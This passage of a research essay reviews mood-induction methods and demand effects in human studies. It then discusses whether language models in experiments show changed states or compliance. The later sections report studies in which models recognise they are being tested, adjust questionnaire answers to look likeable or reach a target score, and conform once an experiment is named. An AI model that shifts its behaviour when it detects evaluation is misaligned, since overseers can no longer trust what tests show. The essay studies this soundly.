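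The ranking also draws on studies from 1975 to 1990, before researchers developed the main sets of film clips in use today, as Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues point out.

Joseph, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *The Manipulation of Affect*, combined far more data, from 874 samples with 53,509 people. Some of their more detailed results appear in Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026), in *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness*:

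| Target of the induction | Samples | Average effect (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Any affect | 874 | 1.32 |
| Negative affect | 665 | 1.59 |
| Positive affect | 346 | 0.91 |
| Happiness in particular | 84 | 0.62 to 2.18, depending on the procedure |

The rows for negative and positive affect add up to more than 874, presumably because some samples went through both kinds of induction. For positive affect, film clips, autobiographical recall and posed facial expressions had effects above 0.90. Jokes had an effect below 0.50, as did music without an explicit instruction about mood. The happiness figures come from only 9 to 18 samples per procedure, so chance may explain part of this range.

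Films with an explicit instruction again had the largest effect overall, though not for positive affect alone. Standard material also had a larger effect on the whole than recalled or imagined events, which are personal. This suggests that an event doesn't have to concern the subject to change her mood, at least as measured by ratings.

Negative inductions may be stronger because people tend to react more to bad events than to good ones. Another possible reason, which Naranowicz (2022) notes in *Mood effects on semantic processes*, is that people usually arrive at the laboratory already in a mildly good mood. But Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues' combination of film and music worked about equally well for positive and negative moods.

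Joseph and colleagues also found that inducing positive emotion reduces negative emotion, and vice versa. One would expect this if pleasant and unpleasant feelings are two ends of one scale. But it doesn't help rule out compliance, because a participant who has guessed that she is supposed to feel sad would also know not to report feeling cheerful.

Experiments that test several procedures side by side avoid the problem of comparing results from different laboratories. *How does this make you feel?*, which compares four procedures, cites early experiments in which recall and music worked better than Velten's statements. In another experiment, a film, a stressful interview, punishment and harassment all led to similar levels of self-reported anger. Similar ratings don't establish that someone who watches a film about an injustice is in the same state as someone who has just suffered one.

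### What δ corrects for, and what it leaves in

Joseph and colleagues report δ instead of *d*. By convention, δ is an estimate of the effect in the whole population from which the samples come. Analysts who use it usually give more weight to larger samples and correct for unreliable questionnaires. An unreliable questionnaire adds random noise to the ratings, which widens their spread and so lowers *d*. To undo this, analysts divide the observed effect by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, a number between 0 and 1:

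δ = *d* / √reliability

The sadness scale that Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues used has a reliability of about 0.87. Correcting for measurement error on that scale would raise an observed *d* of 1.23 slightly, to a δ of 1.32. But the correction deals only with random error. If everyone in the sad group adds ten points to please the experimenter, the scale remains just as reliable, and the correction enlarges the effect of compliance along with the effect of mood.

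A before-after effect and a between-group effect can also differ a good deal for the same shift in mood. In the invented experiment used earlier to explain *d*, controls averaged 62, the sad group averaged 41, and the standard deviation was 16, so *d* was 1.3. Now suppose that a single group gave both ratings, 62 before the induction and 41 after it. Many researchers would then divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which depends on the correlation *r* between the two ratings:

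standard deviation of the changes = 16 × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

If people who start high also tend to finish high, with a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 10 and *d* is 2.1. With a correlation of 0.5, *d* is 1.3 again, even though the average change in mood is the same in both cases.

The two designs also compare mood with different baselines. In Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues' happy groups, joviality rose by about 0.7 standard deviations from before to after, but the gap between these groups and the neutral ones was 1.35 standard deviations, presumably because the neutral groups became less cheerful while watching a documentary about magnets. Both figures are correct, but their average would not be meaningful. A reader who compared a before-to-after change from one study with a between-group gap from another could easily and wrongly conclude that the second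 procedure was twice as strong.

### When subjects do not know the purpose

Westermann and colleagues found smaller effects when experimenters controlled for demand characteristics or did not tell subjects what the experiment was for. *Discrete Emotions Predict Changes in Cognition, Judgment, Experience, Behavior, and Physiology* (Lench, Flores and Bench, 2011) covered 687 studies of happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety, with nearly 50,000 participants, and also found stronger effects in studies without a cover story. According to Naranowicz, films in Joseph and colleagues' data had their strongest effect when experimenters told participants that the aim was to change their mood.

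Naranowicz leaves open whether this knowledge makes people more responsive or more compliant. Researchers recommend strengthening a film induction by explaining its purpose, asking viewers to get into the mood, and having them imagine being one of the characters. This advice doesn't settle the question, because each step could well make a willing viewer sadder but also makes it clearer which rating the experimenter hopes to see.

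The drop in effect when studies hide their purpose could overstate or understate the effect of compliance. It overstates it if telling people to try to feel a mood actually helps them feel it. People who simply closed their eyes and tried to feel sad reported about as much sadness as those who read Velten's statements, and some of them probably did feel sad. An experimenter who hides the purpose can't give this instruction, so the drop would also include the loss of its real effect on mood.

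It is too small if subjects can guess the answer anyway. Moulds and colleagues point out that a cover story does not hide the material itself, and people may report distress after seeing pictures of famine because that is the decent response. They also suggest that someone who has passively watched such pictures may think a mood questionnaire is about the pictures. She would then report a low mood without being in one or wanting to please anybody.

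The studies in these meta-analyses were also not randomly assigned to hide or reveal their purpose. A laboratory that invents a cover story may also choose milder material or measure mood more carefully. The direction of the result withstands these doubts and is the same in all three meta-analyses.

A film with an instruction to enter the mood ranks first, but a subject who felt nothing could easily give the expected answer. False feedback with a good cover story changes ratings less, but that change may be better evidence that the person felt something. *On the Induction of Mood* (Martin, 1990) compared 16 techniques on both success rate and possible demand effects, whereas an effect-size table by itself covers only success rate.

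### Behaviour and bodily reactions

Measuring behaviour gives a partial check on whether demand explains the effects of mood induction. Westermann and colleagues found that inductions affect behaviour less than they affect self-reports, but still more than zero. They concluded that demand could explain some of the effects but not all. Lench and colleagues also found stronger effects on self-reports than on other measures.

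Compliance would produce this gap, since ticking a box is easier than changing how one writes or remembers. But the gap would exist even if every participant were honest, because writing speed depends mostly on a person's handwriting, and mood can change it only slightly.

Some instruments are also not very sensitive. In an experiment that Moulds and colleagues describe, software for scoring facial expressions detected when people were looking at pleasant pictures, but its scores did not differ between unpleasant and neutral ones. An experimenter who relied on this software could therefore miss sadness that a procedure had induced.

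Mood induction changes behaviour, which is strong but not decisive evidence that it works. Subjects can fake some behavioural measures, and the sentences or pictures may change behaviour through something other than mood, as when Velten's happy and sad statements both impaired recall.

Lench and colleagues also found that changes in experience, behaviour and physiology were correlated across their studies, as one would expect if an emotion coordinates all three. If participants were merely complying when they filled in a questionnaire, their heart rate shouldn't have changed as well. Changes in cognition and judgement mostly weren't correlated with the others. Lench and colleagues took the results as support for the view that anger, sadness and anxiety are distinct states that organise a person's reactions.

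Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013), in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*, went through the same data and disagreed. Two inductions should be easy to tell apart if they produce distinct states, and for negative emotions they were not. These are the effect sizes when one negative emotion is compared with another:

| Comparison | All measures | Physiology | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and sadness | 0.27 | 0.19 (14 studies) | −0.18 (6 studies) |
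| Anxiety and sadness | 0.26 | 0.11 (20 studies) | −0.12 (4 studies) |
| Anger and anxiety | 0.13 | 0.06 (27 studies) | 0.20 (5 studies) |

None of the differences in physiology or behaviour between emotions such as anger and sadness was reliable. In self-reports, the same kinds of comparison gave differences between 0.24 and 1.61, all significant.

Lindquist and colleagues think that people construct an emotion by interpreting a general bodily change in context. A sceptic could argue more simply that participants recognise a sad film as sad and an unjust one as infuriating, and choose the matching word. The behavioural figures are weak evidence for either account, because four to six studies are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The physiological figures are more reliable, but Lench and colleagues combined measures as different as heart rate and skin conductance, so opposite changes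 might cancel out.

These comparisons also explain an apparent conflict about the best procedure. Lench and colleagues found that pictures were the most effective, while the other two meta-analyses put films first. But Lench and colleagues measured how well a procedure separates one emotion from another, rather than how far it moves people from a neutral mood. They also found larger effects when comparing happiness with a negative emotion than when comparing two negative emotions, because happiness differs more from sadness than anger does from anxiety. This doesn't contradict the finding that negative inductions move people further from a neutral mood than positive ones do.

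*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 studies that had induced emotions in healthy adults and recorded reactions of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate, sweating and other functions that people don't control deliberately. If each emotion had its own bodily fingerprint, every instance of anger should share a pattern of reactions that sadness and fear lack.

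Average activity rose on about 59% of the measures, so the inductions clearly affected people's bodies. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and it varied a great deal within each emotion. Siegel and colleagues think this variation is to be expected, because an angry person may shout, freeze or cry, and each of these makes different demands on the heart and lungs.

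The type of induction, such as film or imagery, explained little of the variation, and no common laboratory method seems to reveal a fingerprint. This weakens the objection that laboratory inductions are too weak and that a stronger method would reveal the pattern, but it doesn't rule out a fingerprint that appears only in real danger.

A pulse reading can therefore help to show that an induction affected someone, provided that effort or surprise can't account for the reading, but it can't show whether the person is sad or angry. To tell those apart, researchers still depend on self-report, the measure that compliance distorts most.

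### How long an induced mood lasts

Timing may explain another part of the gap between ratings and behaviour. Participants usually rate their mood right after the induction and then start the task meant to measure its effects, when the mood may already be fading.

Kuijsters, Redi and colleagues (2016) measured how quickly this happens in *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*. Fifteen people went through three sad inductions on separate days, and another fifteen went through three anxious ones. The inductions were a 100-second slideshow of 20 pictures, a film clip of about three minutes, and another of about ten minutes. For anxiety, the long clip was the scene from *The Deer Hunter* in which prisoners have to play Russian roulette. Participants thought the study was about bodily reactions to films and pictures.

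Participants rated their pleasure and arousal before the induction, immediately afterwards, and then every two minutes for eight minutes. Between ratings they watched kaleidoscope patterns, because people in a pilot test had found the waiting boring and annoying, which would also have affected their mood.

In the anxious group, pleasure stayed reliably below its starting level for two minutes after the slides and for six minutes after the short film. After the long film, it was still reliably lower at eight minutes, although the difference at four minutes was not significant. People are unlikely to have recovered at four minutes and relapsed at six, so these times are only rough. Self-rated arousal was no longer reliably raised after two minutes for any of the procedures, but skin conductance suggested that the films had a longer effect.

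The mood faded along a logarithmic curve, which is steep at first and then flattens:

change in mood = *a* + *b* × log(*t* + 1)

Here *t* is the number of minutes since the induction, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the ratings. On any curve of this form, half of the recovery over the first eight minutes happens in the first two, because log 3 is half of log 9. If an experimenter spends those two minutes explaining the next task, a good part of the induced mood will have faded before the task starts.

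Kuijsters and colleagues report that earlier studies gave mixed results on how long induced moods last. Moods from Velten's statements had disappeared after an intervening task in one study and after a ten-minute wait in another. In other studies, the unpleasantness remained after a task but the arousal had gone. The quick fading of these moods fits badly with the 35 minutes reported for a version of the Velten procedure that included a quiet period for the mood to develop, and with the excluded Cyberball players who were still affected hours later. The effects of exclusion may last longer because people keep thinking about being left out, whereas they have little reason to keep thinking about a slideshow.

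The fading is weak evidence against compliance. Participants could easily guess that a frightening film should make them feel worse, but it was probably harder to guess that they should recover sooner after slides than after films. They might have reasoned that 100 seconds of pictures should not upset anyone for long, but few people probably reason like that while filling in a form every two minutes.

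### Missing studies and unmoved people

Published effect sizes are probably too large. A researcher who wants to know how sadness affects memory first has to make people sad. If the mood check fails, she is likely to change the procedure or drop the experiment, and the failed induction never reaches a meta-analysis. When Siegel and colleagues corrected for this kind of publication bias, their estimates of bodily change, which were not large before, became smaller. The same bias could affect the behavioural results. Bias can more easily account for a small effect than a large one, so the claim that effects on behaviour are larger than zero is less secure than the claim about ratings.

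Mood inductions have a weaker record online than in the laboratory. In 2015, Ferrer and colleagues combined studies of online inductions and found that they did not reliably induce happiness, although video did better than other online methods. Mageras and colleagues point out that the happiness result rests on only three studies, so it may only reflect a lack of data. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues suspect that the procedures in the combined studies were too diverse, and their own online combination of film and music had a large effect.

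Mageras and colleagues tried again with short clips from three films and 166 people, who rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The participants also rated their sadness, anxiety and calmness, partly to make the study's purpose less obvious. Happiness rose, but only by a *d* of 0.43, and the researchers used no neutral film for comparison.

Matching a clip to what makes a person happy did not make it work better, although the researchers had hoped it would. They thought that people who care most about pleasure, for example, might respond best to the café scene in *When Harry Met Sally*, and people who look for meaning to the pupils standing on their desks in *Dead Poets Society*. This was a weak form of personal relevance, because preferring a type of scene doesn't give viewers anything to gain or lose from it.

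A sizeable share of these participants did not become happier. In *Acute Effect of Physical Exercise on Negative Affect in Borderline Personality Disorder*, a small pilot study, a film clip meant to lower mood also failed to do so in some participants. Negative affect rose in 18 participants and stayed the same or fell in the other 10, and the average effect was 0.46.

People who show no change in mood, or a change in the wrong direction, need not be a special type who resist mood induction. The pilot study's effect size of 0.46 is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about 32% of people should fall into this group. The study found 36%. With an effect of 1.3, calculated in the same way, the share would still be about 10%. Some of those people will have felt the mood and rated it carelessly, and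 others will have had a pleasant thought during a sad film.

Mageras and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers consider the expected success rate when deciding how many people to recruit. Clark preferred sad music to Velten's statements because almost everybody responds to it. But a high success rate is not always a good sign, because a procedure with an obvious purpose would also get the expected rating from almost everybody.

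## Telling a changed state from compliance in a language model

A language model can give the answer an experimenter expects without suspecting anything or wanting to please. "Demand characteristics" therefore covers several processes in a model, and a control that rules out one may not rule out the others.

### How a model arrives at the expected answer

A model can comply without recognizing that it is in an experiment. The simplest way is to follow an implied instruction. Usman's "pressure" comment, for example, presented a narrow shortcut as acceptable. A model can also play a role that the prompt describes, as Liu and colleagues' models may have done after receiving the profiles of human participants. Or it can continue the tone of the text, which probably explains much of GPT-4's anxiety after the trauma stories.

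A model may also recognise a published experiment and reproduce the result it saw in training. Or it may recognise only that someone is testing it, and behave as it does in tests.

Questionnaires make it easy for a language model to recognize that it is being tested. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked* describes a study in which models recognized, after a handful of personality questions, that they were taking a psychological survey, and tended to give answers that made them look likeable. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common questionnaires and found that they could recall the items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a particular score. A self-rating from such a model is therefore a very weak manipulation check.

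Larger models also tend to reproduce published results better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine laboratory experiments from operations management. Qwen-7B failed to reproduce the results of six, while Qwen-72B reproduced seven. Wekenborg's group may therefore have found stronger reactions in larger models only because those models are better at predicting how an experiment turns out.

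### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) came closest to measuring demand effects in models directly. Bose repeated classic psychology experiments with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. Each experiment also had a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content.

One was Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject answers. The others in the table test framing (preferring a sure option when the outcomes are described as gains but not when they are described as losses), sunk cost (continuing a project because of what one has already spent) and anchoring (basing an estimate on a number someone has just mentioned). These are the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

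| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, % of trials | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 | 37 |
| Framing, difference in points | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 | 50 |
| Sunk cost, difference in points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Anchoring, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |

When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the model sometimes stated the correct length and then gave the group's wrong answer. The equivalent in a mood study would be a participant who feels fine but ticks "sad". Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under either prompt, so this kind of compliance varies widely between models.

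The model never showed the sunk cost effect, so it did not reproduce every famous result on request. Invented content did not always remove the effect of the name. The framing effect was even larger with invented content, perhaps because the model had learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and could apply that to any story. Bose also proposes giving the experiment the wrong name, a control that nobody seems to have run. If a conformity task labelled as a study of anchoring produced anchoring, the model would be following the label.

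People seem to be less sensitive to such information. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* told some of its 2,254 participants the hypothesis. This changed what they believed the study was about, but there was no evidence that it changed their behavior. The comparison is loose because none of the three experiments was about conformity.

### Recognising a test

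In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and had 12 models classify them. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, the ones from a pool of 20 that worked best for that model. Most asked directly whether the transcript was a test. One of the indirect questions was whether the user already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. That question would easily expose a test in which the user rejects every solution to an impossible puzzle.

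The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. On an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

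These scores show what models can do when asked, and the question itself may make them suspect a test. If the question makes every transcript seem more test-like by the same amount, the score does not change, but it could affect ambiguous transcripts more than clear ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on asking can fully solve this problem.

Researchers can read a model's activations instead of asking it whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished tests from real use in the activations of six open-weight models, although the models' answers only partly reflected the difference. Post-training made the difference sharper. However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such readings respond overwhelmingly to the typical layout of a benchmark and fail on free-form prompts.

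Recognising a test does not necessarily change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance changed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models when they believed they were being observed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's written remarks about being tested have little effect on what it does. These findings need not conflict with Bose's 83%, because a model that knows only that it is being tested doesn't know which answer the tester expects, whereas the name "Asch" reveals that answer.

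Training may also make models habitually guess the purpose of a task. *Demand Characteristics*, a blog post, argues that models already know about reward models and alignment tests when they begin reinforcement learning. If reasoning about what a task is testing happens to lead to higher-scoring answers, training strengthens that reasoning.

A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a mood experiment most when it differs between conditions. Seven rejections in a row look more like a test than seven thank-yous do. If a model is more careful in tests, it will then make more careful choices after the rejections even if its mood hasn't changed. An experimenter can check for this difference by showing the transcripts from both conditions to fresh copies of the model and asking Li and colleagues' questions about the transcripts.

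### Cover stories and instructions

An experimenter usually doesn't need a cover story with a model, because she can leave the purpose out of the prompt. But *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) found that when the prompt doesn't describe the experimental design, changing the treatment also changes what the model infers about things the prompt doesn't mention. The paper studied how demand for 40 products depends on price, and a model given a higher price might, for instance, infer that the shop is more expensive. Similarly, a model told that eight of its answers were wrong may infer that the questions were tricks or that the marker was strict. The experimenter can state the difficulty and the marking rules in every condition, but she can't anticipate everything the model might infer.

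*The Red Herring technique* (Laney, Kaasa and colleagues, 2007) added a decoy to the cover story. The researchers tried to give students a false memory of having loved asparagus, or been sick from it, as children. They told the 187 students that the study was about personality and food preferences, but planted hints in the questionnaires that it was really about childhood obesity. At the end, they admitted the deception and asked the students what the real purpose was. Most had not guessed it, and the researchers could separately analyse the few who had.

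Both parts of the technique would work with a model. A session could contain hints that it is about, say, the formatting of answers. Afterwards, the experimenter could ask the model what the study was for in a copy of the conversation, so that the question could not affect the original. No published mood-induction study of a language model appears to have done this.

A placebo instruction needs more adaptation. Finegan and Seligman's participants did not report a mood just because the instructions named one, but a model very probably would. The control is therefore of little use with self-ratings, but it becomes useful if the outcome is a choice unrelated to mood. The experimenter could give neutral feedback, tell the model to feel disappointed, and see whether its choice shifts as much as it does after failure.

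She could also do the reverse and tell a failing model to stay calm. Soligo and colleagues did this to collect calm answers from Gemma. Their reassurances lowered its average frustration in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of the responses still scored 5 or more. So Gemma was evidently not just following the clearest instruction about emotion in its prompt. But the reassurances included the message that proving a puzzle impossible would also be a win, so they changed what counted as failure as well as how to react to it.

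### Simulators, unrelated tasks and delays

Orne's simulators were people who respond poorly to hypnosis and were told to pretend to be hypnotised. The closest equivalent for a language model is a copy of the conversation that leaves out the failure and instructs the model to answer as a frustrated assistant would. A model may be much better at pretending than a student, for the same reasons that its sadness after Velten's sentences is hard to interpret.

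An instruction to act a part can also override the rest of the prompt. In an experiment on returning favours, Bose gave gpt-oss-120B a one-sentence description of its character. As a warm, cooperative character it always agreed to a costly request, and as a sceptical one it almost never did, whether or not the other party had done it a favour first. If a simulator group always gives the same answer, that shows only that the instruction was too strong.

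A task unrelated to the induction is still the best outcome measure, but experimenters can't use human studies to predict which way a model's answers will shift. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steered small models towards various emotions and had them play economic games. Several models playing the responder in the ultimatum game shifted in the same direction as people, but several shifted slightly the other way in a game about escalation. Experimenters should also count refusals, because if refusal rates differ between conditions, comparing only the completed answers means comparing different selections of cases. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups in a named textbook experiment, it refused 24% of the time without a character description and about 2% with one.

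Measuring people's mood after a delay shows whether it outlasts the event. For a model, the delay is neutral text placed after the event. If the experimenter deletes the event and everything the model wrote in response to it, a conversation that contained a failure becomes identical to one that contained a success, and the model assigns the same probabilities to its next answer in both. A "carried-over state" in a model must therefore be something the model recomputes from the transcript.

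*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found traces of this kind of carry-over in activations. When a conversation switched from one type of behaviour to its opposite, the activations usually turned by less than the angle that normally separates the two types. The carry-over was not specific to emotion, so an effect that lasts through ten neutral messages is not necessarily a mood.

### Controls that people cannot offer

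An experimenter can copy a conversation to get subjects with exactly the same past, but the copies must then differ only in the event. Even Usman's three-message design did not quite meet this requirement, because the wording of the final message also varied between conditions.

The experimenter can also make the event happen to another agent. In the report, she might attribute the eight wrong answers out of ten to a different assistant, whose results the model has to file. If the model's next choice shifts as much as it did after its own failure, reading about a failure was enough to cause the shift. Reading the activations can't replace this control because, as Peiris notes, the same emotion vectors respond to the situation of a fictional character, a user or the model itself.

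Internal readings are more useful for checking the role of emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* compared texts full of such words with clinical scenes that contain none. In all six models, activity in the early layers showed whether a text was emotional. Distinctions among eight emotions emerged in later layers and depended on the model's size. An early-layer response to a failure report is therefore not evidence of disappointment in particular.

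Even a later reading may measure something other than its label suggests. Peiris points out that in the Mythos Preview system card, emotion readings for the tasks that models preferred correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but inconsistently with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). These readings seem to have measured how engaged a model was more than how pleasant the task was.

*Do LLMs “Feel”?* kept emotion words out of all its input texts, so that those words could not cause differences in activation, and then guided the model to express various emotions. This precaution is sensible for locating emotional expression, but the guidance must still convey which emotion to express, and a mood induction has to omit that guidance too.

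The experimenter could use steering to suppress the "sad" vector while the model processes the report of its failure, and see whether its later choice returns to normal. Suppressing a random direction of the same size should make no difference. If it also changes the choice, the model is reacting to the interference itself.

### Training a model to make gloomy choices

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) changed the models' weights instead of using prompts to induce a state. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B on 1,000 everyday situations, each with four numbered responses. Some versions learned to output only the number of a depressive response, such as staying home from a party so as not to bring everyone down. Others learned to choose suspicious or healthy responses.

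The researchers then had the models complete the words "I feel". After healthy training, the most likely next word was "grateful" (40%). After depressive training, the most likely words were "tired" (8%) and "sad" (5%). The test prompt contained no instruction to be sad, so the models were not following one.

Milano and Marocco also trained controls that chose at random or chose any negative response. The table gives the probability that the Qwen versions assigned to depressed or paranoid answers on two clinical questionnaires:

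| Training | Depressed answers | Paranoid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Any negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Training on negative choices in general raised both scores, while depressive and paranoid training each mainly raised one. This is good evidence that the content of the choices mattered.

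The questionnaire scores are weaker evidence of a changed state than they seem, because the depression questionnaire, like the training task, required a number from 1 to 4. A model trained to pick the gloomiest item in a numbered list could do the same on the questionnaire. The sentence completions don't have this problem. But the responses in the training data described depressive thoughts as well as actions, so the model had read plenty of language about worthlessness even though it only had to produce numbers.

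The researchers also compared this training with role-play. When told to act paranoid, a Qwen model without this training kept adding that it was an AI and urging the user to seek help, while the trained version just described its suspicions. Role-play therefore did not reproduce the whole effect, although the disclaimers may only show that Qwen's safety training was still working. The change from training resembles a lasting trait more than a mood, because it remains in every new conversation until someone retrains the model.

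### An effect size without people

Milano and Marocco report *d* values between 1.28 and 2.05, calculated over 10 prompts. A high value means that the shift was consistent across those prompts, but doesn't show how the shift compares with differences between people. The values therefore aren't directly comparable with those for films, even though they look similar.

Most studies calculate *d* over repeated answers from a single model. The standard deviation of those answers depends largely on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. If a lower temperature halves the standard deviation and leaves the averages unchanged, *d* doubles, even though the event affects the model as much as before.

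Bose had the same difficulty when asking models what share of others would agree with their preferences. The "others" were further samples from the same model, and 200 such samples are closer to one person answering 200 times than to 200 people. They agreed with each other far more than people do, so the model seemed to underestimate agreement by 4 to 19 points, whereas people usually overestimate it.

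Collecting more samples doesn't help tell a changed state from compliance. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that simulating more trials doesn't remove a model's bias. It cites four simulated experiments in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects and got two of the smaller ones wrong. An induction study is more informative if it reports the shift in percentage points for each model and how much that shift varies between tasks.

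### A worked design

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter gives a model 200 different ten-question quizzes, hard enough that the model can't easily check its score. She makes four copies of each finished conversation and adds a different report to each copy. Two of the reports state that eight answers were right, and two that eight were wrong. In each pair, one report also names a feeling, as in "a delightful result" or "a disappointing result". This gives 200 conversations in each of four cells.

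The model then advises a gardener on two seed mixes. One will produce 60 flowers for certain. The other will produce either 20 or 110, with equal chances. The message states that the average is 65, so the model doesn't need to calculate it. Neither answer sounds sad. Before looking at any results, the experimenter steered separate copies of the model with the "sad" vector and found that they chose the certain mix more often. She predicts that the model will also choose it more often after failure.

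The table shows how often the model would choose the certain mix under two explanations:

| Report | A state carries over | Only emotion words matter |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no emotion word | 40% | 47% |
| Failure, no emotion word | 55% | 48% |
| Success, with emotion word | 39% | 39% |
| Failure, with emotion word | 57% | 57% |
| Gap without emotion words | 15 points | 1 point |
| Gap with emotion words | 18 points | 18 points |

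In the first pattern, failure changes the choice without any emotion word, and adding the word makes little difference. In the second, the word accounts for nearly all of the change. Both patterns give identical results in the last two cells, so an experiment that included only those cells could not distinguish between the two explanations.

With 200 conversations per cell, each gap has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so the gap of 15 is reliably above zero. The gap of 1 is compatible with an effect of 10 points, so it doesn't show that failure has no effect. The difference between the two gaps in the second pattern is 17 points, with a margin of about 14, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. These margins treat all the conversations as independent. Comparing the four copies of each quiz directly would usually narrow them. Running one quiz 200 times would be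 a mistake, because the result might hold only for that quiz.

A simulator group adds 200 copies that receive no report and are told to answer as a disappointed assistant would. If these copies choose the certain mix 56% of the time, acting alone could produce the 55% seen after failure, and the experimenter can't rule it out. If they choose it 42% of the time, about as often as copies did after success, acting is a poor explanation. Even then, acting on instruction might be a bad imitation of role-play that a model begins on its own.

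Another 200 copies should receive the failure report about a different assistant. If they also choose the certain mix 55% of the time, the choice doesn't depend on the model's own failure, and the first pattern loses most of its value as evidence of a changed state. The experimenter should also check whether the failure conversations look more like tests than the success conversations do.

### What an event can call up without emotion words

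Even without the word "disappointing", the phrase "eight were wrong" may activate the concept of disappointment almost as directly as the word would, because people who fail tests in the model's training texts are often disappointed. A gap found without emotion words could therefore come from priming by the situation described. Peiris's situational account also predicts this gap, because a model that has just failed may simply do what agents in that position usually do.

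The report of another assistant's failure tests part of this objection. If a description of failure affects the model only through its association with disappointment, the effect should appear no matter who failed. That association alone can't explain an effect that appears only after the model's own failure, but the model may also have learned how assistants behave after their own failures, which could produce the same result.

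The experimenter can also make the event message the same in both conditions. At the start, she tells one copy of the model that it needs at least 10 points to pass and the other that it needs at least 20. Both later read only "Final score: 12". Any pleasant or unpleasant associations of the message are the same for both copies, so a gap between them can arise only if the model relates the score to its goal.

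That would still leave the learned association between missing a goal and being disappointed. Rewording can't remove it, because a model has to register that it missed its goal before it can react. Removing it wouldn't make the test fairer either, since people also have to learn what a failed exam means before it can upset them. Suppressing the "sad" vector would show whether the shift in choice depends on that vector, but not whether the vector represents sadness or the situation that usually goes with it.
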